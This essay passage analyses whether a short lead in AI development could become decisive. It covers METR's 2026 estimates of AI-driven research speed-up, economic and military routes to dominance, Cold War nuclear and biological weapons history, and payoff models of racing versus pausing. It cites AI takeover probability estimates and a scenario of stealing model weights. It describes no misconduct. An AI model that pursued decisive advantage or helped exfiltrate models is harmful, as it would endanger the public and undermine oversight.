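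As long as the doubling time stays the same, so does the ratio between leader and follower. With a four-month doubling time, a three-month lead is a factor of 1.7 this year and still 1.7 in five years. The ratio grows only if the growth rate keeps rising, because the follower is then always growing at the slower rate the leader had three months earlier.

Forethought illustrates this for national economies with the curve

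$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here Y₀ is the starting level and k is a constant. The curve rises without limit as t approaches T = 1/(kY₀). If a follower moves along the same curve L months later, the leader's advantage at time t is

$$1 + \frac{L}{T - t}$$

With a three-month lag, the leader is 1.25 times as far along a year before T, twice as far three months before, four times as far one month before and 14 times as far a week before. Nothing real grows without limit, so the formula must break down at some point before T, and a short lead becomes enormous only if actual progress follows the curve until shortly before T.

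Whether growth would keep speeding up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement is usually harder to find. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented a paper for METR that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Without more chips and staff, AI progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of capability speeds up research by more than it raises the amount of research needed for the next doubling. Suppose each doubling makes research twice as fast, while the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes three, then 2.25, and in theory an unlimited number fit into 16 months. If each doubling instead makes research only 1.5 times as fast and the next takes twice as much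 research, each takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows unless the company keeps adding chips and staff. A company could therefore get a large speed-up from AI once without setting off an explosion.

The explosion could also be short. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before the available improvements ran out, which would take 18 to 37 days. A follower on the same path six weeks later would reach the same plateau, and most of the leader's advantage would disappear. The leader would have to use its advantage in the meantime. (In the scenario, the AI goes on to design new kinds of system, which could start the process again before the follower arrives.)

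### Whether AI is already speeding up research

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to a passage of its report quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

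METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, that guess attributes 72 points of the 90% increase to AI, which on its own would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That partly reconciles METR's result with Anthropic's. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its progress caused by AI. METR's doubling includes every cause, and AI's share is somewhat less than a doubling. METR also had newer evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models in METR's data, the last of which finished training in September or October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which left out some of the newest models, was 1.7-fold.

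But Anthropic's public estimates may have been too low. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already passed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR also concluded that the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration then under way.

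Other measures give much larger numbers. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that this implies each researcher's total output has at least doubled, provided that each line of code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

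| What the estimate covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Productivity, by staff members' own estimates | about 12 times |
| Code merged per day | 8 times |
| A researcher's total output, by Kwa's argument | over 2 times |
| Progress on Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times |
| The part of that progress due to AI, if METR's 80% is right | about 1.7 times |

These estimates can differ without contradicting each other. If half of a research project is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. METR also considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, since people had answered informal polls with little thought. Benchmark progress is the most relevant of these measures to a race, because it shows how much better the finished models are.

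Benchmarks mostly cover tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures in April 2026, but those three concentrated on programming and mathematics. AI may not have improved as quickly at planning a military campaign or running a factory.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun, partly because OpenAI's results on real research tasks look flat to him. Thezvi concedes that released models alone could suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR's evidence of a sustained speed-up comes largely from unreleased Anthropic models, so it could be right even if Naam is right about OpenAI.

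The estimated size of a jump also depends on where an analyst ends the old trend and begins the new one. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives estimates of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.86-fold to 4.28-fold, depending on that choice. At the top of that range, the 12-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would have grown to 87 hours in the two months before Mythos. METR can't check that figure because its tests are unreliable above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

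Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. METR thinks that other causes also played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that the period before it may have been unusually slow.

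Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals could copy much of what put Anthropic ahead.

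The speed-up is large enough to take the early part of *AI 2027* seriously. If algorithms account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that rate in January 2027. On that assumption, Anthropic was about three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. Thezvi also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI comes close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027.

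But OpenBrain's later multipliers depend on AI systems that do nearly all the research themselves. At Anthropic, AI mainly assists human researchers and can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The evidence supports a speed-up of about twofold, but it doesn't show whether the next doubling will come more easily than this one.

### From better AI to economic dominance

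A leader with much better software still needs chips, power stations and factories before it can outproduce its rivals. A Forethought paper estimates that soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental work), physical capital would double about once a year. At that rate, a six-month head start would give the leader 41% more physical capital, and a six-week head start 8% more. A developer with an eightfold lead in software could therefore have a much smaller lead in physical capital. The author later noted that a full intelligence explosion in software might come first, and that the resulting AI could make factories multiply faster.

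Forethought asks whether a leading country could win by growth alone, without attacking anyone. If growth keeps speeding up as an economy gets bigger, the biggest economy pulls further ahead. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other. To prevent this, the United States would need more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. That is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

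The leader would then have to keep its technology to itself. Forethought considers this the most serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services wherever there are factories and workers. If they helped German manufacturers design and build advanced robots, for example, those robots and much of the knowledge behind them would be in Germany. Blocking such sales would cost the companies revenue and might send customers to China. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

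A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join the team. The commenter believes that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument about secrecy addresses leaks from laboratories better than it addresses exports, because a rival could still take apart a robot it had bought.

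A company would find it even harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that one company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before competitors match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To exceed that, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year instead, the company would have about $1.7 trillion by then.

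Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead, because it would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Forethought suggests that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials first. Nobody knows whether a temporary leader could do that, or whether other countries would let it.

### Military shortcuts and how rivals could resist

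Military dominance might come faster than economic dominance, especially through cyberattacks, which need few new factories. In *AI 2027*, American officials worry that a six-month lead could be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". But an American attack on DeepCent's computers does little immediate damage, because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. A year later, attacks using much better AI slow Chinese progress by 40%. At that rate, DeepCent would need ten months to close a gap that it could otherwise have closed in six.

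Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle. A leader that wanted to force a nuclear-armed rival to submit would have to find and disable its submarines, mobile missiles and command systems almost simultaneously. If the rival had 300 warheads and the attack destroyed 99% of them, three would be left. AI might help to track submarines or shoot down missiles, but the leader would have to trust systems that it could not fully test before the attack. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 also suggests that a clear military lead does not automatically become dominance.

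Nuclear deterrence doesn't stop a leader from outgrowing a follower, winning over the follower's allies or damaging its industry in ways too small to justify nuclear retaliation. The follower might lose most of its influence while keeping its territory and weapons.

The follower could also act before the lead becomes decisive. A state that expects to be dominated forever has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip supply. In the scenario, Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and the Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. The more convincing the case that a short lead would be decisive, the more dangerous it is to be seen to have one. This danger also lowers P, because it falls on an actor that races.

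A rival can catch up with less effort by stealing a model. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese operation copies a model of about three terabytes in under two hours by taking small pieces from about 25 servers. However, the thief gets only the version that existed on the day of the theft. DeepCent then improves it at half of OpenBrain's pace because it is short of chips, so OpenBrain's lead grows again.

### When six weeks or six months could not be made up

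The delay would first have to change who wins. A developer that is eight months ahead would still be ahead after a six-week pause, and one that is two years behind would probably have lost anyway. A rival's permanent victory counts towards P − S only to the extent that racing would have prevented it. A six-week pause could easily change the order among American developers, and by most estimates a six-month pause would use up most or all of the American lead over China.

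The actor would also have to fail to make up the lost time before progress took off. Even when progress is accelerating, a six-week pause puts an actor six weeks behind its original path, whether the pause comes early or late. But an actor that pauses early has longer to catch up by copying, hiring or buying more chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so six weeks then would equal six years at the old pace.

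After that, the feedback would have to stay strong long enough for the lead to become decisive. If doubling times level off at two months, a six-week lead is an advantage of a factor of 1.6, which is hard to turn into control of anything. If progress soon plateaus, the lead shrinks again.

Finally, the winner would have to act before the follower reached the same level of AI. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States would have to triple its economy while everyone else's stood still. That would require the economy to double every 3.8 months with a six-month lead, or every 27 days with a six-week lead. Both are far faster than Forethought's estimate that physical capital would take about a year to double. A six-week lead could therefore be decisive only through something quicker than economic growth, such as disabling a rival's data centres and weapons, or persuading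 a government to shut the rival down. The winner's advantage would then have to survive retaliation, theft and the spread of the technology.

These conditions make the claim less likely to be true than it sounds, though the chance is not negligible. If there are five conditions and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 8%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. In the earlier example, racing became the better choice at even odds once the chance of a decisive lead passed 25%. So people who differ only moderately about each condition can reach opposite conclusions about whether to pause.

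The chance also depends heavily on when the delay happens. In late 2026, with Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace and human researchers still directing the work, a developer that lost six weeks would probably have time to make them up. Losing six weeks would be much more dangerous if AI systems were doing nearly all the research and capability were doubling every few weeks. A developer or state that wants to pause to make its AI safer therefore has reason to do so before that point, although it may learn less from the weaker models it has then.

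## The American nuclear monopoly and the end of its biological weapons programme

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, but the monopoly never became a decisive strategic advantage. In 1969 the United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme for nearly two decades, yet it is hard to find much that the United States lost.

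### A small arsenal

The United States had very few nuclear bombs during its monopoly. The table compares figures that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified with a higher series from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Unfinished or partly assembled weapons may be counted differently in the two series.

| Year | Bombs (Energy Department) | Combined yield in megatons (Energy Department) | Bombs (Gartner) |
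|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

By the Energy Department's count, the United States built 123 of its 170 bombs in 1949, the year its nuclear monopoly ended. The Soviet test that August was the ninth nuclear explosion in history, according to a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council.

Very few Americans knew how small the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon had written most of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, but in a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The secrecy probably helped while the number was low, because Moscow had to allow for a larger one. But it also meant that most politicians who argued about using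 the monopoly did not know how many bombs the country had.

*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a 1949 report by a committee of American officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), estimated the effects of a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. They judged that it would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would make most of its people more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow it later.

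The forecast that the Soviet Union would fight on is believable, since it had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people, ten times as many as the committee expected the bombing to kill. The committee also assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target. Its instructions told it not to consider how many bombers would get through, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff were studying separately.

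Harmon and colleagues still wanted to use atomic bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly and other forces would then suffer far fewer casualties. They saw the bomb as a large advantage in a long war. Holloway likewise describes plans for a third world war decided by campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945.

### Why the United States did not attack first

Some planners wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced postwar planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed that their country should never strike first. Some civilians were more direct, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

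Advocates of preventive war argued that a war in which one side had a few crude bombs would be less terrible than a later one in which both sides had many powerful ones. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* reviews a book by the political scientist George Quester that asks why the United States did not preserve its monopoly by threats or by war. A forum discussion, *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, cites one of Quester's answers, which is that the people who most feared the Soviet Union, and expected war sooner or later, had the most reason to wait until the United States had more bombs.

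Waiting also looked safe. Holloway writes that the Soviet test came several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought probable. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes such forecasts as a crucial influence on policy. A government that expects its monopoly to last into the 1950s has little reason to start a war in 1948 with 50 bombs, especially if its allies in Europe would be the first to suffer. The monopoly had ended by the time the arsenal was growing quickly.

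### What the monopoly won

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the western sectors by air until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade. It may have discouraged Soviet commanders from shooting down the supply planes, which could have started a war. But Stalin had other reasons to avoid war, with much of his country still in ruins, so nobody can say how much the bomb added. The nuclear threat was also badly suited to the dispute, because Soviet leaders could hardly believe that the United States would destroy their cities over access to Berlin, even if they could believe it would use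 atomic bombs to stop an invasion of Western Europe.

The bomb did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe either, or stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Although the Soviet Union lacked the most important weapon of the age for four years, it kept nearly everything it had gained in 1945. But its lag led to spending that a devastated country could barely afford, including on an enormous atomic project and stronger air defences.

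### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one the Americans had tested in July 1945 (Lawyers, Guns & Money, *Today in 1949*, 2023). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed the design to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and according to Holloway it tested the bomb 20 months after the date its government had set in 1946. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It tested a bomb of its own design in 1951, which fits the upper end of that range.

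Without its spies, the Soviet Union might still have had no atomic bomb in 1951. That two-year delay would have made a large difference to the nuclear balance, because by then the United States had 438 bombs on the Energy Department's count, more than two and a half times as many as in 1949.

### Too weak to decide, or never used

One reading of these years is that the American nuclear lead was not decisive, because 13 bombs, or even 50, could not have destroyed the Soviet Union or saved Western Europe from the Soviet army. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, writes that throughout the arms race the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

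The other reading is that the United States could have dominated its rival and chose not to. Events after 1949 give this some support. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, republished by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 369 American weapons and 5 Soviet ones in 1950, and 3,057 American and 200 Soviet in 1955. An American attack would have been far more destructive in those years than at any time during the monopoly, but the United States still did not attack.

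The United States probably held back until about 1948 because its arsenal was too small, and afterwards because its leaders did not want a war that would kill millions and probably ruin Europe. This makes the episode less reassuring for a country that trails, since a rival able to multiply its weapon in months would have been much more dangerous, and a different government might have acted differently. The Soviet Union could not know in 1946 how many bombs the United States would have in 1950 or how willing its government would be to use them, so its hurry to catch up made sense even though the United States never attacked.

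### Why Washington gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its factories, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union had made no matching promise at the time, and it at first opposed a British proposal for a ban.

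The official reasoning was that biological weapons had little military use, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter any attack. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, offers a more calculating explanation. Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, and planners feared that poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap way to counter the American nuclear arsenal. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon could suggest to those countries that the weapons were not worth having. He was also being heavily criticised for using herbicides in Vietnam.

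If that explanation is right, the United States expected to gain from holding back even if the Soviet Union did not follow. In the payoff table, S would have been at least as high as P. That would also help to explain why the United States then accepted a treaty it could not check, since a government that meant to stop anyway had little to lose by signing. The British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention had banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. They and other countries signed the convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

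### What the Soviet Union built

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision partly to scientists who wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, reportedly said that the party would not fund ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

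Many people in Moscow also did not believe that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. In security briefings, the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had even encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the US Army were using a double agent to mislead Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 they used him to claim that an American programme continued in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The surviving Central Committee papers he cites start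 in 1986, so they cannot confirm this.

The Soviet programme grew to 40 to 50 research and production sites. Many of them were under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* dates to 1973. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. According to Zilinskas, the agents it weaponised after 1972 included smallpox, plague and Marburg virus.

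But the delivery systems were sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could reach Europe and China but, in the United States, only Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for the reports of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The scientists Zilinskas interviewed thought the military wanted the weapons for use against China, NATO's ports and airfields, or survivors of a nuclear war, but none of them had clearance to see the plans.

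The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's main institutes, who defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. According to the University of Maryland (2013), a deputy foreign minister told the official who brought him the Soviet reply to one protest that "none of what is written here is true". Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

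### What the United States lost by stopping

The Soviet Union never used these weapons against the United States or its allies, and it could not threaten to use them in peacetime without admitting it had broken the treaty. Zilinskas points out that secrecy deprived Moscow of whatever deterrent value an open arsenal would have had. The United States therefore stood to lose something only in a major war.

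In such a war, most of the harm would have fallen on American allies. Zilinskas thinks every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack with these pathogens. An American stock of anthrax would have let the United States retaliate with disease, but it could already retaliate more reliably with nuclear weapons, and the anthrax would not have protected German farms or British airfields. A larger American programme might have kept employing more experts who could have recognised the Soviet one, though that is speculative.

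Continuing the American programme could also have helped the Soviet Union. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that Soviet designers apparently copied details of American bomblets from carelessly published reports. More American work would have given them more to copy and given Soviet generals a truthful argument for more money. The United States expected too much of the treaty, but it lost very little by misjudging its rival, because P − S was close to zero and may have been negative.

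### Why the two weapons differed

| | Nuclear weapons, 1945–49 | Biological weapons after 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the weapon | Nothing that worked as quickly | Nuclear weapons |
| How the rival's progress came to light | A test explosion, detected within weeks | A defector, about 18 years after the expansion began |
| Turning a lead into usable force | Four years to build about 170 bombs | Still no way to reach most of the United States by 1990 |

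Nuclear restraint would have put the United States at a serious disadvantage because it had no substitute for the bomb. If it had stopped building bombs in 1945 while the Soviet Union continued its programme, it would have needed far larger armies in Europe, and after 1949 it would have faced a Soviet monopoly. Nuclear weapons were such a good substitute for biological weapons that some Soviet officials made the same argument as Washington. Zilinskas describes a group in the defence ministry that saw no need for biological weapons because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

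Detecting a rival's secret weapons work matters more when the rival could do more before anyone noticed. The Soviet Union's eighteen years of undetected biological work produced weapons that hardly changed what it could do to the United States, because its nuclear missiles could already destroy American cities. As many years of undetected nuclear work could have left the United States at the mercy of a large Soviet arsenal. A country can accept a biological weapons ban without inspections in those circumstances, but it would be reckless to accept a nuclear ban without them.

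In both cases, the leading side was slow to turn its technical lead into a military advantage, which protected the side that was behind. The Soviet Union had years to build a bomb while the American arsenal was small, and Soviet biologists spent years learning to modify pathogens that their air force could not deliver across an ocean to the United States.

This protection was partly luck. Nixon's advisers judged biological weapons by what they could do in 1969, and the first experiments in genetic engineering came three or four years later. Ovchinnikov saw the new technique as a way to make diseases that vaccines and antibiotics could not stop. In 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of unmodified strains. If the Soviets had added their engineered strains to it, along with missiles to carry them, the United States would have faced a weapon its 1969 assessment had not considered and might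 have needed years to develop vaccines.

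## The loss in formal models of the race

The American weapons programmes show that the loss from restraint can be large or close to zero, but they don't provide an estimate that applies to AI. Formal models can't measure the loss either. They are useful because building one requires stating exactly what an actor gives up by holding back alone, and small changes to that assumption change the result a lot.

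### Adding catastrophe to the payoff table

In this model, two actors can each build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds it, the builder loses control with probability p, and both then get the catastrophe payoff D. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and its rival gets L for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner loses control with the same probability p. This gives the four payoffs in the earlier table.

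| | What happens | Payoff to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| R | Both hold back | 0 |
| T | Only the actor builds | (1 − p)W + pD |
| P | Both build | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |
| S | Only the rival builds | (1 − p)L + pD |

The loss from holding back alone is

$$P - S = (1-p)\,\frac{W-L}{2}$$

Catastrophe drops out of the subtraction, because the actor faces the same risk whether or not it joins a rival that is already building. By holding back it gives up an even chance of being the winner instead of the loser, and this matters only if the winner keeps control. The gain from holding back when the rival does too is

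$$R - T = p|D| - (1-p)W$$

The actor avoids a catastrophe that it would have risked by building alone, and forgoes a victory that it would otherwise have had.

Let W = 1 and D = −9, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The gain is then positive when 9p > 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. Below 10%, an actor would build even if it knew its rival had stopped. Above 10%, the game is a stag hunt as long as winning is better than losing. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%.

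This threshold doesn't depend on L. An actor whose rival has really stopped can't lose to it, so the fear of losing is no reason to break a joint pause. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that the race is a trust dilemma even if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage. An American who thinks defeat by China would be terrible should demand strong evidence that China has stopped. But on these assumptions, once they have that evidence, they have no more reason to build than someone who thinks defeat would be mild.

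### How bad it is to lose

The loser's payoff matters as soon as the actor is unsure of its rival. Restraint is risk dominant when the loss is smaller than the gain, which here means

$$p|D| > (1-p)\,\frac{3W-L}{2}$$

If losing is as bad as winning is good (L = −1), racing stays risk dominant until p passes about 18%. If the loser nearly catches up (L = 0.8), that threshold falls to about 11%. The table shows how sure an actor would have to be that its rival would hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

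| Chance of catastrophe | Break-even belief if L = −1 | Break-even belief if L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 31% |
| 15% | 63% | 15% |
| 20% | 44% | 7% |
| 30% | 26% | 3% |

For an actor that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, the difference between these two values of L matters only if the chance of catastrophe is between 11% and 18%. That range would be much wider if losing could be worse than −1. If permanent domination by the rival were as bad as catastrophe, racing would stay risk dominant until the chance of catastrophe reached 40%.

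The same numbers can be used to model the risk of a decisive lead. Suppose L is −1 if the rival's lead is decisive and 0.8 if it isn't. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, restraint is the better choice at even odds as long as the chance of a decisive lead is below about 54%. With a 12% chance of catastrophe, that limit falls to about 14%. When the chance of catastrophe is only slightly above the 10% threshold, restraint is therefore the better choice only if the risk of permanent defeat is very small.

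Nobody has measured W, L or D, and estimates of p lie on both sides of every threshold here. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75% for a race at full speed. These figures describe different events over different periods. If they are used for p in this model, the survey medians mostly produce a prisoner's dilemma, while 25% produces a stag hunt in which restraint is the safer choice even if L = −1.

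### When a pause only lowers the chance of winning

In the model above, if one side pauses, the other is certain to get superintelligence first. That might be true of an actor that stops for good, but a developer that postpones a training run by six weeks still has a good chance of winning.

Abraham and colleagues allow for this in their RAND model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence first. The first gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. From their payoffs,

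$$P - S = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

$$R - T = c - (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

The loss is the drop in the slower country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If the loss exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they are in a stag hunt, which the RAND report calls a coordination game. The break-even belief is the loss divided by c, so restraint is risk dominant when the loss is less than half of c.

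In this model, the payoff for coming second does affect whether a joint slowdown is stable, because somebody still develops the technology when both countries go slowly, and either country can improve its chance of being first by speeding up. The fear of losing therefore makes a joint pause less stable unless the pause stops the race altogether. Most proposals that companies and governments discussed in 2026 would only have slowed the race.

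Abraham and colleagues give no numerical values for A, B, c or x. They acknowledge that the second mover might do better than the first, for instance by learning from the first mover's efforts, in which case B would be larger than A and the loss would be negative. The cost c cancels out of P − S, as catastrophe did in the first model, because one accelerating country causes as much danger as two.

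A longer version of their model includes the returns that both countries earn on ordinary AI work in each round before anyone reaches artificial general intelligence. These returns depend on how fast each country is going. If there is a 90% chance in every round that the breakthrough doesn't happen, a country can expect nine rounds of returns. A country that loses $1 billion a round by going slowly would then expect to lose $9 billion, in addition to having a lower chance of coming first. The further away an actor thinks the breakthrough is, the more these lost returns matter to it relative to the final prize.

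*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but that the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. An actor that held back in that situation could fall behind and be sabotaged as well.

### Why a shorter pause is not automatically a safer bet

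A developer or state loses less from a short pause than from a permanent stop, but the short pause also improves safety less. The break-even belief depends on the ratio of the loss to the safety gained, so shortening a pause doesn't change it if both shrink by the same proportion.

Suppose that both actors will eventually build superintelligence whatever they do now, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. A joint pause would lower that chance, while a lone pause would only reduce the pausing actor's chance of winning. If the payoffs are W = 1 for winning, L = −1 for losing and D = −9 for catastrophe, each percentage-point drop in an actor's chance of winning lowers its expected payoff by 0.017, and each percentage-point drop in the chance of catastrophe raises it by 0.09.

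| | Longer pause | Pause a fifth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in a lone pauser's chance of winning | 5 points | 1 point |
| Loss from pausing alone | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| Cut in catastrophe risk that makes a joint pause stable | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Cut in catastrophe risk that makes restraint risk dominant | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |

If the longer pause cut the risk by 2 points and the shorter one by 0.4, the break-even belief would be 47% for both.

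The ratio could favor short pauses if the first weeks of safety work fixed the worst problems. OpenAI's teams found several serious flaws in its systems during an 11-day halt in September 2026, which is weak evidence for this. But some safety research takes much longer, and a pause that ends before that research produces results sets back whoever paused, with no benefit.

Gan expresses this trade-off as the reduction in hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) that would make a lab accept one more month of delay. In a model with three equal labs, a racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3% a month, while 0.25% is enough under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone. The racing lab's requirement is 33 times as high mainly because delay reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize, and partly because it counts only its own share of the danger.

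These figures are inferred rather than measured. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then works out how valuable a head start must be to make them do so. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, this method implies that a lab a year ahead has 2.5 times its rival's odds of winning the prize. If the chance is 25%, it implies only about 1.1 times. The results differ because labs that behave the same way despite greater danger must have more to gain from being first.

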